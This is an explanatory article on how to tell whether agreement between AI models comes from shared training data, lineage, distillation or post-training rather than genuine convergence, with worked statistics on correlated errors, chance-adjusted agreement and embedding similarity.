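# Distinguishing shared training data from genuine convergence when different AI models agree

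## Why separately built models might agree

Language models from competing companies often agree. They may give the same answer to a question, make the same mistake or state the same values, and the lists of numbers they compute internally for an input (their *representations*) may have a similar arrangement. *Agreement* means that two models produce the same or similar outputs from the same input, whatever the cause. Sometimes the cause is a *shared input*, meaning anything both models received in training that could make them agree, such as the same documents or human ratings. Agreement that persists without any shared input is *convergence*. The distinction matters when people use several models to check each other, because if five models picked up a false claim from one web page, their agreement is about as strong as evidence as a single model's answer.

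The forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* describes giving the prompt "Tell me a funny joke" to three assistants available in 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three replied that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything.

The joke is older than all three assistants. *Toward a Quantum Theory of Humor* (2017) includes a version of it in a set of jokes with funniness scores. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a joke, and 119 of the 1,008 jokes it gave were the atoms joke. Jokes about a scarecrow, a tomato and a maths book came up slightly more often. Over 90% of the total came from 25 jokes, all of which already existed online. So the joke could have reached all three assistants from ordinary web pages or from published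 ChatGPT conversations, or raters at three companies could each have rewarded it.

The three assistants generally differ, though. When the post's author asked each for five more jokes, only one joke came from more than one assistant. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* also includes the atoms joke among its sample outputs, yet its classifier, a network trained to guess which of five assistants wrote a text, was right 97.1% of the time.

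### Where a shared input can enter training

A developer builds an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining. This stage usually begins with a network whose weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. The developer runs text through the network and, at each position, adjusts the weights to make the token (word or piece of a word) that came next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any kind of text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant.

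Some models start from another model's weights instead of random ones, and then the shared weights explain the agreement. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that each later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family is based on Gemini 3 Pro. The same can happen across companies, because anyone can download an open-weight model and continue training it. This kind of descent is called a model's *lineage*.

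Shared human-written text is the next possible explanation, and the large assistants are known to have some in common. EU law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both list Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Outsiders can't measure how much the two collections overlap, because only the developers can compare the actual documents. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers who use such well-known datasets don't give the version, and that none lists the websites its own crawler visited.

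Some pretraining text comes from other models. *Distillation* is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can be deliberate, and companies have accused rivals of doing it without permission. It can also happen by accident, when a web crawl picks up conversations that users have posted. One commenter on *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* suggested that after somebody publishes a chat in which an assistant tells the atoms joke, the next generation of models learns that this is how an assistant responds to a request for a joke. The official summaries don't rule out deliberate distillation either. OpenAI names three of its own earlier models as sources of synthetic data and adds "specialized internal and third-party models", without identifying the third parties.

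*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. In preference training, human raters or an AI judge compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Separate companies can end up with similar post-training if they download the same example sets, hire the same data vendors, use the same model as a judge, or write similar rules for how the assistant should behave. OpenAI reports that vendors create some of its data, and Anthropic reports using private datasets from third parties. Neither names the suppliers, so an outsider can't tell whether the two companies share one.

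Liwei Jiang, the lead author of a study of similar answers from American and Chinese chatbots, attributes the similarity to post-training. KQED reports her view that this stage favours safe, consensus answers and penalises unconventional ones. If most raters anywhere would prefer the same inoffensive pun, three companies with entirely separate staff could still train their assistants to tell it.

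Post-training can also turn a slight shared tendency into an identical answer. Suppose two separately trained base models each give the atoms joke 3% of the time and the scarecrow joke 2%. If post-training raises every probability to the tenth power and rescales, the atoms joke becomes about 58 times as likely as the scarecrow joke (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58) in both models. Real post-training is more complicated, but the example shows how shared training text and similar post-training can together produce agreement. How much each contributed can't be determined from the finished assistants alone.

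Web search can also make models agree, independently of their training. The forum post's author also asked for each assistant's "#1 fact about the ocean", and all three chose the ocean's share of the world's oxygen. Two of them, o3 and Gemini, had searched the web before answering. An investigator should turn search off before looking for a cause in the training data.

### Explanations that need no shared text

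Models might agree because they are built alike. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017, and nearly all are first trained to predict the next token. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared models' internal representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1. Trained models averaged 0.612, while untrained networks with random weights averaged 0.864. A high CKA score therefore can't be evidence that two models have learned the same thing, or that they have learned at all.

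Some of the agreement may also be an artefact of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this with a *null baseline*, the similarity to expect if the relation under test were absent, which they estimated by permuting the data. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared, but the models still agreed about which inputs are close neighbours. The choice of measure can even reverse the conclusion about architecture. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared the directions between pairs of inputs and found that random networks scored near zero while trained ones scored well above it.

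Agreement between written answers is also hard to measure. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, tried to quantify how similar chatbot prose is, but had difficulty because the same meaning can be expressed in countless ways and identical wording can mean different things.

The remaining explanation is that the task or the world favours one solution. Two students who both answer 56 to 7 × 8 need not have copied. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, as models grow more capable, their representations approach a common statistical model of the reality behind their data. Phillip Isola, one of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that vision and language models are similar because "they're both shadows of the same world."

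### Levels of independence

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of genuine convergence the more they already had in common, so it helps to sort comparisons by how independent the models are.

| Level | What the models have in common | What agreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | One model descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor | Very little, since relatives agree by default |
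| Same documents | Training text, but each model started from its own random weights | The result doesn't depend on the accidents of one training run; quirks of the documents could still produce it |
| Different documents of the same kind | Only the type of source, such as English web pages | No particular document is necessary; habits common to that type of writing could still produce it |
| Different languages, periods or senses | Neither documents nor type of source | The habits of one body of writing are not enough; the world, general human interests, architecture or measurement remain |

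Comparisons of large models rarely reach the third level fully. Shang and colleagues call complete independence of training data "unattainable" at the present scale, and note that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping web collections. Researchers in this field conventionally call models "independently trained" if they differ in architecture, training objective and data selection, without requiring *disjoint data* (training sets with no item in common).

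Even at the last level, the content of the models' training data can overlap. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models of roughly a billion weights each, built by separate groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, and found that their representations still aligned. The paper describes the models as "sharing nothing but the objective of modelling text", which is too strong, because newspapers in all five languages cover the same wars and football matches, and translated books circulate in each. Alexei Efros of Berkeley raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine to a well-known comparison of vision and language models, which used Wikipedia pictures with their captions, pairs that contain much the same information by design. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, including Efros, found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that alignment falls when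 pictures and texts no longer match one to one, and that the structure the two kinds of model share is coarse.

The best candidates for genuine convergence may come from scientific models. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* describes an MIT comparison of 59 of them. Some take molecules as coded strings, some take the positions of atoms in space, and others take protein sequences, yet their representations are similar. A habit of English prose is a much less likely cause of this similarity.

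### Is human writing a confounder?

Researchers disagree about whether the common statistics of human writing count as a shared input. Suppose two models train on disjoint halves of the English web and end up similar. A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis would say this is roughly what convergence means. On this view, people write about the world, so the regularities found in both halves are largely regularities of the world, and subtracting them would remove what is being studied. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that models converge toward a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. For text, that structure includes the people who write it, and the claim leaves open what else it includes.

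The opposing view is that people write in patterns that have little to do with the world. They repeat popular misconceptions and mention the unusual more than the ordinary. Two models could learn these patterns from text that doesn't overlap and agree closely while both being wrong about the facts.

*Representing Beauty* tries to get around the problem with neuroscience. *Representing Beauty* (2025) cites evidence that deep learning models and human brains arrive at similar representational geometry, and argues that common datasets therefore can't be the whole explanation, since no brain trained on a web crawl. I̶t̶

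 is a fair point against the narrowest version of the objection. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions that the models trained on, so a resemblance between model and brain could pass through human choices about what to record.

The atoms joke appears on so many pages that if the English web were split into disjoint halves, both would probably contain it, and two models trained on separate halves might both tell it. Under the lenient definition, that is convergence, even though nothing about atoms or the task of telling jokes makes this joke the right one. Shang and colleagues call separating shared data from shared world structure an open question. Until it is answered, anyone claiming convergence should at least state the level of independence at which the claim holds.

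### Shared errors and the likelihood ratio

Scholars who study hand-copied manuscripts have long faced the same problem when working out which copies of a text descend from a common source. They look at mistakes. Copies that share only correct readings need not be close relatives, because, as the University of Zurich's *Common errors method* explains, the ancestor of all the copies would already have contained those readings. A shared mistake is better evidence if several copyists are unlikely to make it independently and a later copyist is unlikely to correct it. Both conditions, which come from the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, are matters of degree.

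For language models the rule becomes: shared errors and shared arbitrary choices point to a common source, while shared correct answers say little. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, worked out the corresponding mathematics for biological species. Let X be a particular answer that models A and B both give. The likelihood ratio compares how probable that is under each hypothesis:

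$$LR = \frac{P(\text{A and B both give X} \mid \text{common source})}{P(\text{A and B both give X} \mid \text{separate sources})}$$

Let *p* be the probability that a model gives X. With separate sources, both give it with probability *p*². With a common source that both reproduce faithfully, the probability is just *p*, so the ratio is 1/*p*. If training since then may have changed the answers, Sober and Steel's simplest model gives

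$$LR = 1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,s$$

where *s* is the probability that neither answer has been redrawn since the common source. Here are three illustrative cases:

| Answer both models give | *p* | LR if *s* = 1 | LR if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct year of a famous battle | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.06 |
| The atoms joke | 0.12 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| One particular wrong year | 0.01 | 100 | 50.5 |

If the odds of a common source start at 1 to 20, a likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 5 to 1, while a ratio of 1.1 barely changes them.

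The 0.12 for the joke is ChatGPT's rate in early 2023, used as a stand-in for *p*, which depends on the rival hypothesis. If that hypothesis is that two companies trained separately on the English web, *p* is the rate among web-trained assistants. That rate may be high, which would make the joke poor evidence of distillation. If the rival hypothesis is that the models had no human text in common, *p* is tiny and the joke is strong evidence against that hypothesis. An outsider can estimate *p* by putting the question to models with narrower, better-documented training data. According to the table of EU summaries in Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Swiss AI reports using public datasets and no synthetic data for Apertus-70B. That makes the model a reasonable reference for testing suspected distillation, although model-written web text could still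 have got into those datasets.

Correctness is only a rough guide to *p*. Darwin thought useful traits were nearly worthless as evidence of descent, and whales and fish do have similar shapes because both swim. But the genetic code is useful too, and Sober and Steel point out that biologists still treat its near-universality as strong evidence of common ancestry. Two correct explanations of photosynthesis that use the same odd analogy are stronger evidence of a common source than two that merely get the chemistry right. The ratios multiply across questions only when the answers are independent under each hypothesis, so ten errors from one bad encyclopedia article count as roughly one. A model also draws on millions of sources, unlike a careful copyist's manuscript, so a shared error may reveal a common source for that answer without revealing anything about the rest of the model.

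*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) applies similar reasoning to real models. It tested four companies' models on the features of 300 writing systems and found that they misjudged the same features. Models that guess tend to guess common features, so the study corrected for how common each feature is, and the agreement became stronger. By the manuscript scholars' rule, this is good evidence of a common source. The paper also states that the four models "do not share their training data in any direct sense", but outside evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Claude was one of the four, and Anthropic lists Common Crawl as a data source for a slightly later Claude, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. The most likely common source is human writing about scripts, which has its own long-standing biases, but the error pattern alone can't rule out that some of the models learned those biases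 from another model's text.

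## Measuring agreement on questions with right answers

Agreement is easiest to measure on multiple-choice tests, because each question has few possible answers and an answer key identifies the correct one. Outsiders can measure it from the models' answers, without access to their weights or training data. But the raw percentage of matching answers is a poor measure because it depends mostly on accuracy. Two highly accurate models agree on almost every question because both are right.

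### Subtracting chance agreement

Suppose two unrelated models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. Both will be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). On a third of that 4%, they will pick the same wrong option by luck. So they should agree on 65.3% of the questions:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8 \times 0.8 + \frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{3} = 0.653$$

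Now suppose they actually agree on 80%. The chance-corrected score divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.800 - 0.653}{1 - 0.653} \approx 0.42$$

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always give the same answer. If both models were 95% accurate, they would agree on 90% of the questions by chance alone, so raw agreement of 90% would not be evidence of a link between them.

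Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a version of this score called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). They started from an older measure, error consistency, which records only whether each answer is right. Under that measure, two models count as agreeing even when they choose different wrong options. CAPA counts this as disagreement, and it can also use the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement then becomes the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

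$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here *D* is the set of questions, and *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the two models' probabilities for option *o*. If one model puts 49% on A and 51% on B, and the other does the reverse, their top answers differ, but their observed agreement is 0.50 rather than zero. Two copies of a model that splits evenly between A and B also get 0.50, so a low CAPA score doesn't rule out a close relationship. If a closed model returns only an answer, an outsider can set the probability of that answer to 1, which gives the calculation in the 80% example.

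### When both models are wrong

A simpler measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on the questions they both miss. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used it in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* to compare more than 350 models across three datasets.

On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a site for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average there was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair on HuggingFace and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

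A regression then estimated how much each shared trait adds to agreement on joint errors:

| Trait of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 |

On Helm, a model's accuracy matters far more than its developer. The architecture effect on HuggingFace is harder to interpret because many entries there are fine-tuned versions of somebody else's base model. Two entries with the same architecture may come from the same base model, so the figure probably mixes the effects of design and inherited weights. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The better models again had more similar errors, but the developer made no clear difference.

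Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 stand out on Helm. Both missed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,000, and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87%). Two Llama models known to be related reached only 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the Google and Writer models, but a result this extreme is good reason to test for shared weights or distillation.

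Goel and colleagues found the same link in 130 models, with CAPA rising as accuracy rose. They sorted the models into five accuracy groups and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group, so that similarities among one company's models wouldn't inflate the result. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis also suggested that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be enough to make models more diverse.

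### The effective number of models

Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion, and the size of the loss is easy to work out when answers are numbers. Let *N* models each make an error with variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between any two models' errors. The average of their answers then has an error variance of

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\,r\right]$$

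If the errors were independent, averaging *M* models would give a variance of σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, applied this to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. The researchers measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1. The errors of single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. At that correlation, one answer from each of 30 models is equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) ≈ 1.65 independent answers. Thirty answers from one model, with a correlation of 0.906, are equivalent to only 1.10.

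Adding models barely helps after a point, because *N*_eff can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.69 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for panels of models that judge other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their mean error correlation was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.79. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the models share on every question, and averaging doesn't remove it.

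The correlation needs a null baseline, as Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) shows, perhaps unintentionally. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro dropped the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and concludes that the three models are "a single oracle with noise".

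But Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models in a pair therefore have the same number subtracted from their forecasts, and that alone makes their errors correlate. Imagine two forecasters who pick random numbers between 0 and 1, on questions where half the outcomes are yes. The shared outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast a variance of 1/12, so their errors correlate at

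$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

Two random number generators would thus score almost as high as the three models. The right baseline depends on how many questions resolved yes and how widely the forecasts vary. The 0.77 may therefore still reflect some real similarity, but it isn't enough to establish any by itself. Anyone with the forecasts could check by computing the correlation separately for the yes questions and the no questions.

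The Fermi errors are also calculated by subtracting the same true value from every model's answer, which can itself make the errors correlate. Fortuna and Bertalanič can rule out most of this problem because they removed the part of each error that varies linearly with the size of the true answer. After this adjustment, the correlation between models' average errors on each question fell only from 0.827 to 0.689.

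### Why models miss the same questions

Some questions lead almost everyone to the same mistake, so a shared mistake on one of them is poor evidence of a common source. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Legal exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, so the 87% might be due more to their skill than to the models' training.

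CAPA and the simple chance rates in Kim and colleagues' study treat all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dropped that assumption. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match. If nearly every model that misses a question picks B, a match on B adds little to the pair's score. Some excess agreement remained on their ten benchmarks, averaging 0.167 for pairs whose free-form writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar, where 0 is chance.

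That baseline uses each model's overall error rate, as if mistakes were equally likely on every question, so hard questions can still produce excess agreement. It also cancels out anything that affects all 38 models, such as a misconception they might all have learned from the web, because that raises the baseline too. The method is better for finding unusually similar pairs than for explaining why models in general agree.

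Two models' errors can also match because both tend to guess the same letter, such as C, when they don't know the answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controls for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions that both missed, which preserves its letter preferences, and checking whether the models' real answers agree more often than the shuffled ones. The study had only 46 questions, and one comparison with 12 shared wrong answers wasn't statistically significant. Rotating the options is a more direct check, because a model with a letter preference tends to keep choosing the same letter, while one with a real misconception tends to keep choosing the same text. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, did this with 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the letters, and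 it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali also found that using one random seed or one set of worked examples for a whole test can create patterns within a single model's errors, so an investigator should vary both.

Hard questions make models fail together even if they have nothing else in common. The usual control is to compare models only on questions of similar difficulty. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by the disagreement among its 100 human labels. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty gave an average correlation of 0.060, far below the observed 0.391. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 13.5% with finer difficulty groups. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kohli's control is good but incomplete, since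 a question can be easy for people and hard for every language model. Grouping questions by how many models miss them would solve that problem, but it would also remove the shared weaknesses under study.

**Errors in the answer key** distort error agreement more when the models are accurate. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions and the key is wrong on 30 of them. Two unrelated models that each get 40% of the questions wrong would match on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, which is close to chance. If each got only 10% wrong, they would match on 73%, because most of their joint "errors" would be correct answers to questions with a bad key. Some of the rise in error agreement with accuracy that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found could therefore come from the tests. Another possible cause, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that better models rule out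 the implausible options and err only by choosing the plausible one.

The remedy is to check the answer key, starting with questions where the models agree with each other against it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found 29 such questions among their 529. Four had a verifiable value, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the average error the models shared by only 5.3%, so the key wasn't the main cause. All 15 models also pulled their estimates towards about a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. This wasn't the main cause either, since it accounted for a median of 17% of the variation in a model's average error from question to question.

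The agreement that remains after these controls may come from a common source, but it is unclear what kind. If a developer's own choices of data and post-training were the main cause, models from one family should have more similar errors than models from different families. In the Fermi study, the error correlations were 0.833 within families and 0.825 between them, a difference well within chance. Errors were somewhat more similar among models of the same generation than among models of different generations (0.871 against 0.824), though this was one of many exploratory tests. Seven of the 15 models were Qwen models, which supplied nearly all the same-family pairs, so the family result may not hold for other developers. It is consistent with a cause shared across companies, such as widely copied web text or the difficulty of the questions.

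Spiro tested whether the models' biases had a human origin by comparing their average bias on five topics with that of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT's release. The two correlated at 0.87, and Spiro takes this as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. With only five data points, the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. Outsiders can run every control described so far, but they would need the training data to confirm that a particular error came from particular documents.

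### The errors about writing systems

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, the study of 300 writing systems, is useful for testing these explanations because it lists many of the individual errors. Hiroki Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each script, on matters such as writing direction, pictorial origins and religious use. The models' accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%. All four were wrong on the same 172 items, compared with about five expected if their errors had been independent.

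Fukui attributes this to what has been written about lesser-known scripts. Much of the web's text about them comes from missionaries, colonial scholars and travel writers, who focused on the sacred and the exotic. On this account, the models learned the same distorted descriptions. In 137 of the 172 cases, they said a script had a feature that it lacks according to the answer key.

A shared heuristic would produce much the same pattern. All four models wrongly answered that consonant letters in the Wancho script, invented in India in 2001, have a built-in vowel, as they do in most Indian scripts. A model with almost no information about Wancho could have generalized from those other scripts, even if its training data contained no false statement about Wancho. A general tendency to answer yes when the answer is uncertain would also help to explain the 137.

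The answer key is the biggest difficulty. Religious use accounts for 75 of the 172 errors, and in all 75 the models answered yes and the key has no. The question is whether a script is *used* for religion, but Fukui defends these entries by saying the scripts aren't *primarily* religious. Fukui also acknowledges that scribes copied Buddhist sutras in both Mongolian and Manchu, so yes is a fair answer for those two. Other entries look plainly wrong. According to the key, Hiragana and Arabic don't use diacritics, although Hiragana has marks that turn *ka* into *ga* and Arabic has marks for short vowels. The key also has no for whether Egyptian demotic is written from right to left, which it is.

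Fukui repeated the analysis without the religion question. The models still misjudged the same features, with average correlations of 0.87 for false yeses and 0.94 for false noes, and 97 unanimous errors remained. So religion wasn't the only cause, but this doesn't rule out errors in the answer key, because diacritics and writing direction account for more than two-fifths of the 97. The ratio of false yeses to false noes also fell from 3.9 to 1.8. Real shared errors such as Wancho remain, but the total of 172 overstates them by an unknown amount, and the study is weaker evidence of a common source than the headline correlations make it appear.

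Specialists could settle much of this by recoding the disputed features without seeing the models' answers. An investigator could separate heuristics from memory by asking about invented scripts, each with a made-up name and a plausible region. No document describes these scripts, so if all four models still call them religious, the models are guessing from a general pattern. Asking half the questions in reverse ("Is this script purely secular?") would expose a bias towards yes. The general pattern could itself come from the textual record, but tracing it there would require searching the training text.

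## Measuring sameness in open-ended writing and tracing when it appears in training

A request for a metaphor or a slogan has no answer key or fixed list of options, so the scores used for multiple-choice tests don't apply. An investigator first has to decide when two texts count as the same answer. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow past us like water" share no important words, but most readers would say they express the same idea.

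### Turning text into numbers

The usual tool is an embedding model, a separate network that converts a text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The embedding model needs only the text, so outsiders can use this method on closed models. Cosine similarity then compares two embeddings, *u* and *v*, as if they were arrows:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

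The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. For a larger set of answers, researchers report the average score over all pairs, or the share of pairs that score above a threshold such as 0.8.

Topic, format, length and tone all affect the score, so a high one doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. Clustering algorithms, which sort nearby embeddings into groups, have the same weakness. Labelling by idea avoids embeddings altogether. A person or a language model reads each answer and records its main idea, which for a metaphor is the thing the subject is compared to (its *vehicle*). If idea *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the answers, the effective number of ideas is

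$$N_{\text{ideas}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The effective number of ideas, calculated as the exponential of Shannon entropy, is 2 when two ideas are equally common. It is also about 1.9 when one idea appears in 80% of responses and two others appear in 10% each, so the share of the most common idea is worth reporting too.

In some tasks, the answers come with labels that can be used to match them. Kayser-Bril asked chatbots for lists of 200 dates in world history and matched the events by date, so that "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima" and a plain mention of the atomic bombing would count as the same event. On average, two ChatGPT lists shared 18 events per 100, and a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. It's hard to know whether 14 is a lot without lists written by people for comparison.

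### The "Artificial Hivemind" study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to compare answers on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, selected 100, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

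Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, but they come from the same developer and may well share weights or post-training data.

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of answers from 25 models, most fell into a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues wrote that the causes of the similarity between models "remain unclear due to proprietary training details", and suggested shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic data as possible causes. KQED reported Jiang's view that post-training is responsible, but the study did not test that.

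Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the metaphors in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new ones from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, obtained 2,150 of the original study's answers from 43 open-weight models, and had a language model label the vehicles. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, and ranked third or lower in both sets.

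The answers had one dominant metaphor, the river, and a long tail of rarer ones, so the two-group description was wrong. In the new data, a two-dimensional plot captured only 25–41% of the variation between embeddings. The tail also overstates the variety, because much of it came from five models that often offered several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 new answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

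For this topic, the correction makes the models look more alike. About 211 of the 2,150 original answers lacked a river. Each of the 43 models gave 50 answers, so at most eight models can have left the river out of more than half of theirs. But time is an unusually favourable example, because it produced the least varied answers within each model of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all 12, the most common idea made up about 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

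### What score would different ideas get?

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a null baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but they describe this in the caption as "not a matched baseline". Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, since they at least share a topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a more demanding baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs in two ways, by having a language model label the ideas and by clustering the embeddings.

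| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from the responses answering the same request. The shared request doesn't explain all of it, because the original pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas (61.2/32 ≈ 1.9 and 61.2/20 ≈ 3.1).

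This excess is weaker evidence of agreement between models than it seems, because the 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model. The closest available figures for different models are the averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Answers with different ideas would score about 0.71, so the least similar models' answers may have little in common beyond the request. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o score well above that, at 0.81.

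Another measure in the original study does compare models directly. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a request, 50 from each of 25 models, and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. Those 50 would all come from one model if each model's answers were distinctive, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody knows what the count would be for 25 genuinely different writers.

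The labels have a similar gap. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a popular human metaphor. A match on such a metaphor is poor evidence of copying, just as two people who complete "as busy as a" with "bee" need not have spoken to each other. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison, but didn't use them because they suspected that most had been written with a chatbot.

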